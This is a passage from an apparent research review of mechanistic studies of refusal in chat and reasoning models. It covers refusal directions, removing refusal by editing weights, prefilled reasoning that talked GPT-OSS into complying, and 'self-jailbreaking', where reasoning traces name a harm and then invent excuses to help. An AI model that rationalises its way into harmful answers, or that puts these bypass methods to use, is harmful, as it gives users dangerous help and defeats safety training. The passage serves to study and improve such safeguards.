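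The refusal direction developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed it at the template token where the chat model begins its answer, then looked for an earlier version by comparing harmful and harmless requests at the same token in the pretrained model. The two directions had a similarity of 0.155, which is low but above chance, since 95% of random directions with matching variance stayed below 0.070. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the pretrained model's direction settled into its final form without moving towards the refusal direction, and their similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

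The paper exaggerates the contrast by comparing 0.155 with 0.999. The 0.999 is a similarity between states within pretraining, while the 0.155 is a similarity between the model before and after chat training. Over that same span, the moral subspace had a similarity of 0.757. The moral directions also come from the words of the texts, whereas the refusal direction comes from a template token, and pretraining does little to train a model to encode a decision there. The difference between 0.757 and 0.155 is still large, and Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that chat training built most of the refusal gate seems reasonable.

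Moral content isn't the same as harm recognition. A story about a cyclist can have moral content without being a request for help with a crime, and the harm direction in OLMo-3 overlaps the moral subspace only moderately (0.46 on the paper's measure). Tsatsos offers better evidence that harm recognition originates in pretraining. In that work, probes separated safe from unsafe prompts in pretrained models that had received no refusal training. Training rotated the representation without destroying it in both studies, and by similar amounts: 30 to 35 degrees during the distillation Tsatsos measured, and 40 degrees in OLMo-3.

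### What the refusal decision depends on

Reblitz-Richardson next used interchange patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to test how much of this moral content affects refusal. The test uses pairs of similar requests, one morally acceptable and one not, such as a request for help managing an employer's funds honestly and a request for help embezzling them. Copying the activations behind the decision from one run into the other moves the model along its refusal direction, and the size of the movement shows how much refusal depends on what was copied.

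The experimenter can also copy only part of the difference between the two requests. If copying the whole difference moves the refusal reading by 10 units and copying only the moral part moves it by 3, the moral part transfers 0.3 of the effect. Reblitz-Richardson copied 1, 3, 8 and 16 of the main directions along which morally loaded and neutral texts differ. A second reading, along a direction that separates approving from disapproving judgements, served as a comparison.

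| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement transferred | Effect on refusal transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgement kept responding as more moral directions were added, while refusal levelled off after three. Copying the single harm direction transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow perception of harm and makes little use of the model's wider moral knowledge.

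If the harm direction transfers a third of the effect, about two-thirds is unexplained. Some of that could still be harm recognition, since Zhao and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of harm. It could also be due to wording, or to something nobody has identified. The experiment is stronger evidence that refusal ignores most moral content than that it depends on harm alone.

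The experiment is also small. Reblitz-Richardson, the sole author, registered the analysis in advance and published the data, but the refusal figures rest on 42 pairs of requests. The gap between the moral subspace's share of the effect on judgement and its share of the effect on refusal was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether the shares differ. At an earlier layer the two shares were closer, 0.53 for judgement and 0.43 for refusal.

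OLMo-3 is also not ideal for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17% of the requests at the top of a scale of harmful intent. The patching experiment measured internal readings, not refusals. Judgement and refusal are also not completely separate. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the judgement direction at one layer, refusals of 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 74, while ablating random directions did not change any refusals.

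Most importantly for reasoning models, these results come from the instruction-tuned OLMo-3, which doesn't write long reasoning traces. Its moral subspace stayed stable through reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show it would stay equally stable through training for long reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson took a few measurements on OLMo-3-Think, the version trained to reason at length, and its refusal direction also overlapped little with the moral subspace. But by the paper's own checks, such overlaps tell us little at the token where the model decides, because even moral directions can't be distinguished from random ones there.

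### Differences between model families

Refusal doesn't depend narrowly on harm in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it seems to draw on moral content broadly. Copying the moral directions transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone transferred 0.59. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, at 0.54 for the moral directions and 0.38 for harm alone, but Reblitz-Richardson had only 19 pairs and could not say which of the other two models it resembled.

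Removing the refusal direction from the weights gave results consistent with this difference:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral judgements correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, the edit eliminated refusals with little effect on moral judgement. In Llama-3.1, it removed only about half of the refusals and also damaged moral judgement, as we would expect if the two share more of their internal computation in that model. The judgement test had only 48 items, but random edits of the same size left Llama's score at about 75%. If these differences are general, the same reasoning training could break the link between harm recognition and refusal in both of two model families but damage moral judgement in only one of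 them. Nobody has tested this, and a comparison of three models that differ in many other ways can't establish it.

GPT-OSS-20B is the only model in the main comparison that was trained to reason before answering. Its harm direction at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to the refusal direction at a later position, which extends Zhao's separation to a reasoning model. But when Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the end of the request, the similarity was 0.977, a nearly circular result because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts. Within the reasoning trace, the similarity was 0.49. The apparent separation therefore depends heavily on the measurement position. The paper did not run the patching experiment on this model.

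GPT-OSS also differed from Llama-3.1 in how easily its refusals could be changed. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmful request was legitimate, it complied with 6 of 10 requests it would otherwise have refused, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat. The opposite argument made it refuse all 7 harmless requests tested. Llama-3.1, which writes no reasoning trace, seemed to fix its refusal in earlier layers, before the point where the answer begins. The GPT-OSS rates are rough because so few requests were tested, but they show that text in the trace can change the model's decision in either direction.

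### Refusal without recognition

If the two signals are separate, a model should also be able to refuse without recognising any harm. In Zhao's experiments, Llama 2 refused some harmless requests even though its activations at the end of the request grouped them with other harmless requests. Alarming words such as "strangle" can apparently trigger a refusal even when the model does not represent the request as dangerous. Using the harm score instead of the models' own refusals would have corrected between 78.5 and 100% of these mistaken refusals.

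Reasoning models seem to do something similar with requests that really are harmful. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that answer safely can also explain the danger. They wrote 2,000 prompts, annotated each with its risks, and gave them to 19 reasoning models. GPT-4o judged whether the final answer was safe and, separately, whether the reasoning trace had identified every risk. Its judgments matched those of human experts in 93.7% of cases on a test set.

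Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro gave safe answers 93% of the time but identified the risks correctly only 37% of the time, close to the best score of 38%. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave safe answers 98% of the time and identified the risks correctly 31% of the time. Over five attempts at the same prompt, Doubao answered safely every time on 86.5% of prompts but explained the risks correctly every time on only 18.6%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models have memorised what the harmful requests in their safety training look like and refuse anything similar.

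The benchmark covers three kinds of failure, and Doubao's scores on them differ greatly:

- *Over-sensitivity*: the prompt mixes risky and harmless material, and the model treats all of it as dangerous. Doubao reasoned correctly 60.6% of the time.
- *Cognitive shortcut*: the prompt contains several risks, and the model notices only the obvious ones. Doubao was correct 17.7% of the time.
- *Risk omission*: the prompt contains a subtle risk, and the model overlooks it. Doubao was correct 68.6% of the time.

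The low overall score comes mostly from prompts with several risks, which make up 60% of the benchmark, as calculated from the published averages. A model that spots one serious crime in such a prompt but misses a second has a good reason to refuse, yet it is still counted as having failed to identify the risks. Zheng and colleagues also kept only prompts on which at least three of five reasoning models, including Doubao, had shown the problem. The results are therefore good evidence that safe answers often follow an incomplete account of the danger, but they greatly overstate how often models refuse with no recognition of harm. A written trace can also omit a risk that the model represents internally.

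Later studies count mismatches between reasoning traces and answers in both directions. *Chain of Risk* distinguishes "leak" cases, in which unsafe reasoning comes before a safe-looking answer, from "escape" cases, in which harmless-looking reasoning comes before an unsafe answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines both into a single contradiction rate. That rate is hard to interpret here because a model that plans a crime and then declines to help raises it as much as one that notes the danger and then helps.

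The two mismatches don't seem to be equally common. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), which is separate from Zheng's benchmark of the same main title, found that unsafe answers mostly follow unsafe reasoning and relatively rarely follow safe reasoning. Models could still be recognising harm and complying anyway, because a trace is also unsafe if the model notes in it that a request is illegal and then works out how to carry it out. The paper also found that automatic safety classifiers judge traces less reliably than final answers, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

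Harm recognition and refusal can be closely linked even if they are separate signals. *SafeRBench* (2025) scored reasoning models on how well their traces identified the user's intent, and found a correlation of about −0.95 between that score and the riskiness of their answers. Models that were better at inferring intent also refused explicitly more often. However, these comparisons are between whole models, and differences in safety training may affect both recognition and refusal, so they can't show that recognising the harm in a particular request leads a model to refuse it. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, one of the weaker performers, scored 71 for awareness of intent, and its traces frequently recast malicious goals as reasonable ones.

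## Refusal lost at the first token of the reasoning

A reasoning model begins its reasoning trace at the point where a chat model would begin its refusal. Yang and colleagues found that the refusal signal drops at the first token of that trace in three distilled DeepSeek models. They call this drop "onset refusal collapse".

### Following the refusal signal into the trace

Yang and colleagues paired each distilled model with an instruction-tuned chat model from the same family: R1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-7B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and R1-14B with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They took refusal directions from the chat models and used them to analyze the distilled models.

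To find these directions, the researchers first used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with as few changes as possible. For example, a tutorial on making a bomb became one on building a model. They then estimated how much each attention head contributed to the chat model's choice between "Sure" and "I", which usually leads to "I'm sorry", and selected 200 of the most influential heads. They ablated these heads and measured how the activations changed at each layer, excluding any change carried over from the previous layer. The refusal vector v for each layer is the direction that best matched the remaining change, reversed to point towards refusal.

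The refusal projection strength S measures how far the activations h at token t point along these vectors, averaged over all L layers:

S_t = (1/L) × Σ (h_l,t · v_l)

Token positions count from the start of the model's output, so t = −1 is the last prompt token and t = 0 is the first generated token. On harmful prompts, the distilled models' projection strength stayed partly in line with that of their chat counterparts up to t = −1. At t = 0, projection strength fell sharply in the distilled models but stayed high in the chat models.

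### The size of the drop

To put a number on the separation, Yang and colleagues took the gap between the two models, G_t = S_t(chat) − S_t(reasoning), and measured how much it grew from the last prompt token to the first generated one. They divided the growth by the average size of the four readings involved:

R = (G_0 − G_−1) / average of |S| over both models and both tokens

Suppose the chat model scores 10 at the last prompt token and 10 at the first generated token, while the reasoning model scores 9 and then 2. The gap grows from 1 to 8, an increase of 7. The four readings average 7.75, so R = 7 / 7.75, or about 90%.

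The table gives the measured values for 100 harmful prompts per pair. The last column restates each value in the terms of the example. The chat model stays at 10, the reasoning model starts at 9, and the column shows where the reasoning model would have to end up.

| Reasoning model | Measured R (95% interval) | Equivalent fall from 9 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 189% (180 to 200%) | to about −9 |
| R1-14B | 100% (91 to 109%) | to about 1.4 |
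| R1-7B | 20% (15 to 25%) | to about 7.2 |

The gap widened in all three pairs, but only slightly in R1-7B. Yet R1-7B answered more harmful requests than R1-8B, the other smaller model, on every benchmark in the paper. If the drop at the first token were the main cause of harmful compliance, we would expect R1-8B to answer more. The comparison involves only two models, and R1-7B is fairly distantly related to the model it is paired with, since DeepSeek built R1-7B from a mathematics model. Still, R doesn't seem to work as a measure of how unsafe a model is.

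R can also rise without a collapse in the reasoning model's score. If the chat model's score doubled from 10 to 20 in the lead-up to a refusal, and the reasoning model's stayed at 9, R would be 83%. The distilled models' scores do fall in the plotted readings, so the name is fair, but the percentages may combine that fall with a rise in the chat models' scores.

By t = 0, the chat model has typically written "I" and the distilled model "Okay". Activations at a token partly reflect the token itself, so some of the difference between the models may come from these words rather than from whether the model will refuse. R1-8B's projection strength also dropped noticeably at the first token on harmless prompts, where there was nothing to refuse, while R1-7B's stayed comparatively stable.

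### Changing the first token

Causal tests give better evidence than these readings. As described earlier, adding the chat models' refusal vectors more than halved harmful compliance in R1-8B and R1-7B. Subtracting them raised compliance from 45% to 75% in R1-8B and from 59% to 87% in R1-7B. So the distilled models' remaining refusals depend on much the same directions as the chat models' refusals.

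Those experiments show that the vectors matter, but they don't show that the first token does. Yang and colleagues therefore intervened only at the first token. In one set of tests, they forced the trace to begin with a short phrase about safety. In another, they let the model start as usual but added the refusal vectors to its activations at that token only. The table shows harmful-compliance rates on the StrongREJECT requests.

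| Change at the start of the trace | R1-8B | R1-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| "Safety" (one token) | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| "Please think safety first." (five tokens) | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| "Let's think about safety first." (eight tokens) | 10.5% | 24.6% |
| Refusal vectors added at the first token | 7.4% | 15.0% |

A single word removed most of the harmful compliance in R1-8B and more than half in R1-7B. Longer phrases did not reliably do better, which suggests the models were not simply responding to a more explicit reminder.

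These results are hard to reconcile with R1-8B having lost the ability to refuse. The researchers changed no weights between the first and second rows of the table, and one word can't teach a model to refuse, so R1-8B must already have been able to decline nearly all of these requests.

R1-8B may have learned to refuse from its teacher's traces rather than retained the ability from earlier safety training, since DeepSeek started from the pretrained Llama model and not from Meta's chat version. Vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct presumably work on R1-8B because refusal in both models builds on structure they share from pretraining. Whatever the source of the ability, R1-8B often fails to use it.

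The word "Safety" does two things at once, because it introduces the subject of safety and also displaces the usual "Okay". Yang and colleagues did not report a neutral word, such as "Physics", which would have separated the two effects. Adding the refusal vectors worked about as well as the safety phrases, so strengthening the refusal signal seems to be enough by itself. (Safety phrases also make models refuse more harmless requests, and Yang and colleagues went on to train an artificial token for this position; both matters belong with the other repairs, later in the report.)

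The drop could fit either form of rewiring, override or disconnection. If the signal in the prompt is a refusal signal, then something outweighs it as the trace begins, which is override. But Yang and colleagues averaged their vectors over every token of the prompt, including the ones where Zhao and colleagues found harm recognition and no refusal signal. The distilled models may therefore match the chat models in the prompt because both recognise harm. In that case the distilled models never form a refusal signal, which is disconnection.

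A small experiment on medical requests suggests that harm recognition can be disconnected from refusal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) used verbal readings of a model's internal state at each token. Safety concerns appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, and none of the 20 harmless ones. Refusal language appeared at that stage in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model began to respond. In six other cases, the model complied. The readings showed the same safety concerns, but no refusal stance formed.

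### The habitual "Okay"

The distilled models begin the vast majority of their responses to harmful requests with "Okay" or "Alright". A chat model that opened this way would almost certainly comply, but these openings are much weaker evidence of compliance in the distilled models, which also use them when they eventually refuse.

Yang and colleagues traced how the model arrives at the first word of its reasoning by applying its final output step to the activations at earlier layers, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the later layers, "Okay" and "Alright" became the most probable words, while "I" and "Sorry" became less probable. By the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45. This happened whether the model went on to refuse or to comply.

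Yang and colleagues also estimated which words in the prompt pushed the model towards "Okay" and away from "Sorry". In a request for a detailed bomb-making tutorial, most of the push came from words such as "Write", "detailed" and "tutorial", and much less from "bomb". Across the JailbreakBench requests, the most influential instruction word had about 3.5 times the influence of the most influential harmful word when the distilled model complied, compared with about 2 times in the chat model. They conclude that the model's tendency to follow instructions overrides its sensitivity to harm at this step.

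The evidence for that conclusion is weak. When the distilled model eventually refused, the ratio was 3.3, close to the 3.5 for harmful answers, so the ratio can't explain why the model refuses some requests and answers others. The chat model's result isn't directly comparable either, because the researchers measured what pushed that model towards "Sorry" instead of "Okay".

A simpler reading is that training taught the distilled models to open every trace the same way. This would explain why the refusal signal drops at this point, and why it also drops on harmless prompts in R1-8B. The models don't refuse where a chat model would, but they can still refuse several hundred words later. Any difference between requests that a model will refuse and those it will answer must be in its activations at the opening word "Okay" or in the words that follow.

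### Predicting the answer from the first token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found a large difference in the activations. The experiment gave 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which sounded dangerous, to each of four reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Four safety classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal, and a linear probe learned to predict that judgement from the final-layer activations at the first token of the reasoning trace.

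On held-out examples, the probe used the activations at the first token to predict whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, was 76 to 88%. A second classifier that saw only the first word did little better than chance in any of the models, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.60 over all the prompts.

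The researchers trained probes at 20 positions from the start of the request to the end of the input. The probes predicted the outcome poorly until the last few positions, where their predictions improved sharply. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that s1.1-7B already leaned towards compliance at the last token of the prompt.

The first token can carry this much information about refusal even though the refusal signal collapses there. Yang and colleagues measured the level of the signal, while the probe measures differences between requests. Suppose the signal falls from 9 to 4 on requests that a model will refuse and from 9 to 1 on requests that it will answer. The outcome is then easier to predict, even though the average has collapsed. The probe can also use any direction in the activations, including ones that the chat models' refusal vectors miss.

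A probe that accurately predicts whether the model will refuse doesn't show that the model has already decided. The model may decide to refuse a request for a bomb recipe only after reasoning about it, and a probe could predict that refusal by detecting that the request is blatant. Also, most of the harmful prompts were jailbreaks, which disguise their purpose, so a signal that predicts compliance might mean that the model had not recognised the harm.

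Steering can test whether an early signal affects the outcome. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model's decision whether to call an external tool, which is unrelated to safety. They could sometimes predict the choice before the model had generated any reasoning. Steering along the direction that predicted it changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in the reasoning that followed. An early signal can therefore influence a decision, at least in that setting, though the wide range suggests it often doesn't determine one.

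### Whether later reasoning changes the outcome

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tests when the model decides whether to refuse by cutting its reasoning traces short. The researchers generated eight traces for each prompt, cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. They measured disagreement among those eight responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. This value is 0 when all eight agree, 1 when they split evenly, and 0.44 when seven are refusals and one is compliant.

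The average was below 0.2 in every model with only 20% of the trace in place, compared with an expected 0.875 for eight coin flips. It fell further at later cuts. The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the reasoning.

Disagreement among responses from the same cut can miss changes between cuts, though. A trace that led to eight refusals when cut at 20% and eight harmful answers when cut at 80% would score 0 at both points. Harmful-compliance rates tended to rise as more of the reasoning was kept, except in GPT-OSS-20B, where they fell. So responses from the same cut mostly agree, but later reasoning still has some effect.

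Switching the reasoning off gives an idea of how large that effect is. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome was usually the same, but it differed on 3 to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. In those cases, reasoning mostly made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant with both harmful and harmless prompts, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both.

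Many traces still look as though the model is weighing whether to help. To test these passages, the researchers had three commercial language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15 and 34% of traces changed direction at least once. For every change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it, sampled 100 final responses from each point, and compared the refusal rates.

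About 74% of the changes of direction came when the outcome was already settled, meaning at least 95% of the responses sampled before the change had the same outcome. Depending on the model, 71 to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. A sentence such as "but this could be illegal" is therefore often a poor sign that the model might change course. When a change did have a significant effect, it moved the refusal rate in the direction the text implied in 87 to 98% of cases. Real deliberation is uncommon in these models, but it does happen.

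The labels are somewhat noisy, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. The main conclusion also conflicts with the refusal cliff that Yin and colleagues found at the end of the trace (discussed in a later section). Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that refusal in R1-8B depends on the text of the trace as well as on the activations, so an early signal in the activations can't fully explain it.

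### How the opening sentence can decide the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues asked how much a model's compliance depends on which reasoning trace it writes. They gave four reasoning models 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five traces per prompt, and sampled five final answers from each finished trace. An evaluator scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

If a model settled the outcome before it began to reason, answers from different traces would vary no more than answers from the same trace. They varied considerably more:

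| Model | Average standard deviation of scores, same prompt | Same prompt and same trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

One request asked R1-8B to teach someone how to commit identity theft and use stolen credit cards. Three of the model's five traces for this request consistently led to refusal, and the other two to full compliance.

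Activations at the first token depend only on the prompt and that token. If all five traces in the example begin with "Okay", a first-token probe makes the same prediction for all five, and it will be wrong about some of them. Its high scores in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* must therefore come mainly from differences between prompts. On many prompts the model nearly always does the same thing, but on prompts like this one the outcome depends on what it writes after the first token.

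To find where in the reasoning the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all within a trace. They kept only the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish the reasoning and answer ten times from each partial trace. The sentence after which the ten answers begin to agree is the one that settles the outcome.

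R1-8B agreed early, often after a single sentence. The researchers then forced it to begin with opening sentences from its own traces and generated 15 new completions for each. On the identity-theft request, both of the following openings came after the words "Okay, so". Average compliance was 0.98 with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

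The published examples suggest a consistent difference between these openings, which Yamaguchi and colleagues describe as similar in meaning. The researchers list 28 openings for six requests. Ten refer to the user's request or to someone asking for something, and all ten led to scores of 0.11 or lower on R1-8B. In fourteen others, the model takes up the task as its own, with phrases such as "I'm trying to figure out" or "I need to create", and the scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. The model seems to refuse when it treats the request as another person's, and often complies when it treats the request as its own problem. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the prompts because their outcomes varied, so this is a hypothesis that needs testing.

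The openings had broadly similar effects in R1-7B, where the two identity-theft openings above scored 1.00 and 0.13. R1-7B comes from a different model family but was trained on traces from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore suggest that both models picked up the association from DeepSeek-R1, though they didn't test that model itself.

An inherited association of this kind could explain why forcing the word "Safety" works so well. The word may steer the model away from openings that lead to problem-solving and towards ones that lead to refusal. If so, the distilled models can still recognize harm and can still refuse, but whether recognition leads to refusal depends partly on the opening's wording, which has little to do with how dangerous the request is.

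### A slower decision in GPT-OSS-20B

GPT-OSS-20B was the only one of the four models whose developer trained it directly with reinforcement learning. On the prompts with varying outcomes, its ten answers came to agree gradually over the trace instead of after the opening sentence, as with the other models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be part of the reason. A model that learns by imitating traces could learn to produce text that resembles deliberation but doesn't affect its answer, while a model that learns from rewards has to find reasoning that does.

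The two models differ in more than reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-20B is larger than R1-8B, and OpenAI trained it specifically to reason about safety policies. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the contrast to the training method alone.

The prompts also differed, because the researchers selected them separately for each model. The published examples for R1-8B ask for help with identity theft, a panic-inducing fake news story and a political smear. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a question about which phrases might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm, and a request for a social-media post arguing against surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B refuses most openly harmful requests, so its outcomes vary mainly on borderline ones, where the right response is unclear and we would hope for a slow decision. R1-8B might decide slowly on those prompts too.

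Another comparison counts against reinforcement learning as the explanation. Phi-4-Reasoning learned to reason from worked examples, and Microsoft then trained a copy further with RLVR to produce Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* measured how far apart the activations for eventual refusals and eventual compliance were at each point in the trace. In both versions, they were far apart at the first token, close together through the middle and far apart again at the end. R1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern. Adding RLVR evidently did not delay the early signal in Phi-4, so the safety training and the choice of prompts are more likely reasons for GPT-OSS-20B's slower decisions.

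## Reasoning traces that name the harm and then argue for complying

The opening of a reasoning trace often predicts whether the model will refuse, even though hundreds of words may follow before the answer. In many traces that lead to a harmful answer, the model notes that the request is illegal or dangerous and later gives a reason to help anyway. The failure is rationalisation if the model would have refused without that reason; otherwise, it has another cause.

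### Early evidence from DeepSeek-R1

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., February 2025) described this behaviour soon after DeepSeek released R1. The study compared R1 with DeepSeek's chat model V3, and the distilled model R1-70B with Llama 3.3, the chat model it was built from, using OpenAI's o3-mini as a reference. GPT-4o judged whether each answer to a harmful request was safe.

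| Share of answers judged safe | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Requests to run malicious code | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |

R1-70B did worse than Llama 3.3 on all three tests. R1 did better than V3 on the broad policy test but worse on the two technical ones, so reasoning training did not make every kind of answer less safe.

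R1 usually refused only if it considered safety in its trace and concluded that the request was unsafe. Zhou and colleagues saw this process fail in three ways on jailbreak prompts, in which the user had supplied an excuse for complying. In some traces, R1 identified a danger and then carried on with the task. In others, it raised a concern but accepted the jailbreak's disguise, and in others it never mentioned safety. The researchers gave an example of each but no counts.

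Sometimes a model recognised the harm late in its trace and still refused. In one trace, R1 listed ways to break into an organisation's network, then noted that this was illegal and refused in its final answer. Such cases help explain why R1's traces were less safe than its answers. On the malicious-code tests, GPT-4o rated 50% of the answers safe but only 39% of the traces.

### Excuses the user never offered

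Yong and Bach looked for the same behaviour on plainly worded requests. They use the term self-jailbreaking for cases where a model reasons its way past its safety training even though the user has not tried to deceive it. They tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, which cover topics such as fraud, violence, hate and illegal goods. Each model had 500 tokens for reasoning. GPT-5 then scored the final answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the trace.

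The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60 to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were trained from.

Yong and Bach set a low cutoff for "harmful": they counted any score above 1, and a 2 means a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. Yang and colleagues used a different evaluation and measured a rate of only 37% for R1-8B on StrongREJECT. The rates are therefore hard to compare across papers, but the low cutoff can't explain the gap between the reasoning models and their predecessors, because Yong and Bach applied it to both.

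GPT-5 also labelled the sentences in which a model justified helping with a harmful request. To check these labels, the researchers annotated 250 traces (nearly 8,300 sentences) by hand. When GPT-5 flagged a trace, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the traces the researchers had flagged. It was slightly less reliable on individual sentences, with an F1 score of 89.7.

The excuses fall into six types, which often overlap:

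- *Good intent*: the user may be a security professional testing a shop's defences.
- *A hypothetical situation*: the question is probably a thought experiment, so the law doesn't apply.
- *A good outcome*: knowing what hateful material looks like could help the writer talk a friend out of producing it.
- *A legal exception*: the user may live in a country with looser rules.
- *Education*: the information is for teaching or research.
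- *Fiction*: the user may be writing a story or a game.

Good intent, hypothetical situations and good outcomes were among the most common arguments for complying in a hand-classified sample of 100 traces from five models. The mix of arguments varied by model.

These excuses did not come directly from the reasoning data used to train s1.1, the model family that Yong and Bach studied most closely. Its developers used only supervised learning, so they did not reward the model for finding excuses. Yong and Bach searched its 1,000 training problems for the recurring phrases, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and did not find them. The model presumably learned to write such excuses in earlier training, and its habit of reasoning at length gave it room to use them.

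### How many harmful answers follow an excuse

Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In the rest, GPT-5 found no sentence in the trace that argued for complying. The 500-token limit may have cut such a sentence from some of these traces, and the labels aren't perfect, but in at least one model, most harmful answers can't be explained by written rationalisation.

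More than 85% of self-jailbreaking traces also name the harm. Yong and Bach told GPT-5 to label a sentence as self-jailbreaking only when the model "clearly understands that the request is harmful" and rationalises helping anyway, so a trace that argued for complying without any sign of recognising harm should not have qualified. The figure therefore shows that recognition in these traces was usually explicit. It doesn't measure how often reasoning models name the harm across all their harmful answers.

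Out of 100 harmful answers from one model, 20 to 60 follow a trace with an excuse. If 85% of those traces also name the harm, then 17 to 51 of the 100 answers follow a trace that does both. This is a rough lower bound on how many answers follow a trace that names the harm, because other traces may name it without giving an excuse, as in the R1 traces that mention a danger and then continue. Yong and Bach did not report how many traces do this.

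### Measuring compliance and perceived harm

To see how an excuse affects the model's internal activations, Yong and Bach computed two directions in activation space, one tracking how likely the model is to comply and the other tracking the perceived harmfulness of the request. They computed both from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model from which s1.1-7B was trained, because it followed instructions more reliably.

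To find the compliance direction, the researchers gave Qwen 100 dangerous-sounding questions from XSTest, along with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). They used five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model always to help, and the other told it always to decline. They discarded any response that disobeyed its prompt. The compliance direction at each layer is the mean activation over the words of the remaining helping responses minus the mean over the words of the remaining declining responses.

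They built the perceived-harmfulness direction in the same way, except that Qwen had to classify each question as safe or unsafe. They instructed it to treat every request as harmful in one system prompt and as benign in the other.

A reading is the dot product of the model's activations with the direction at each layer, divided by a constant that makes layers comparable:

score at layer l = (h_l · v_l) / ‖V‖

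Here h_l holds the activations at layer l for the last token of a sentence, v_l is the direction at that layer, and V joins the directions from all layers into one vector.

The second direction may not represent exactly what its name suggests. Qwen was instructed to classify the questions, so the difference between the two sets of responses may partly reflect writing "unsafe" instead of "safe", rather than an assessment of danger.

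Reasoning models, like chat models, seem to keep the judgement of harm partly separate from the tendency to refuse. Yong and Bach used a version of Zhao's reply-reversal test, asking reasoning models to help decide whether a harmful request could cause harm. Steering against the perceived-harmfulness direction made the models call the request safe, while steering against the compliance direction made them say they could not assist. The two directions also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

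At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already leaned towards compliance. This lean arose in the later layers, where its score diverged from Qwen's. The perceived-harm scores at that token depended on how the researchers computed the harm direction. They were negative when the direction came from response tokens, as if the harmful prompts seemed safe, but strongly positive for both models when the researchers recomputed it from prompt tokens. The level of this score therefore means little by itself, but a change in it during the trace may still be informative.

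### What a single excuse changes

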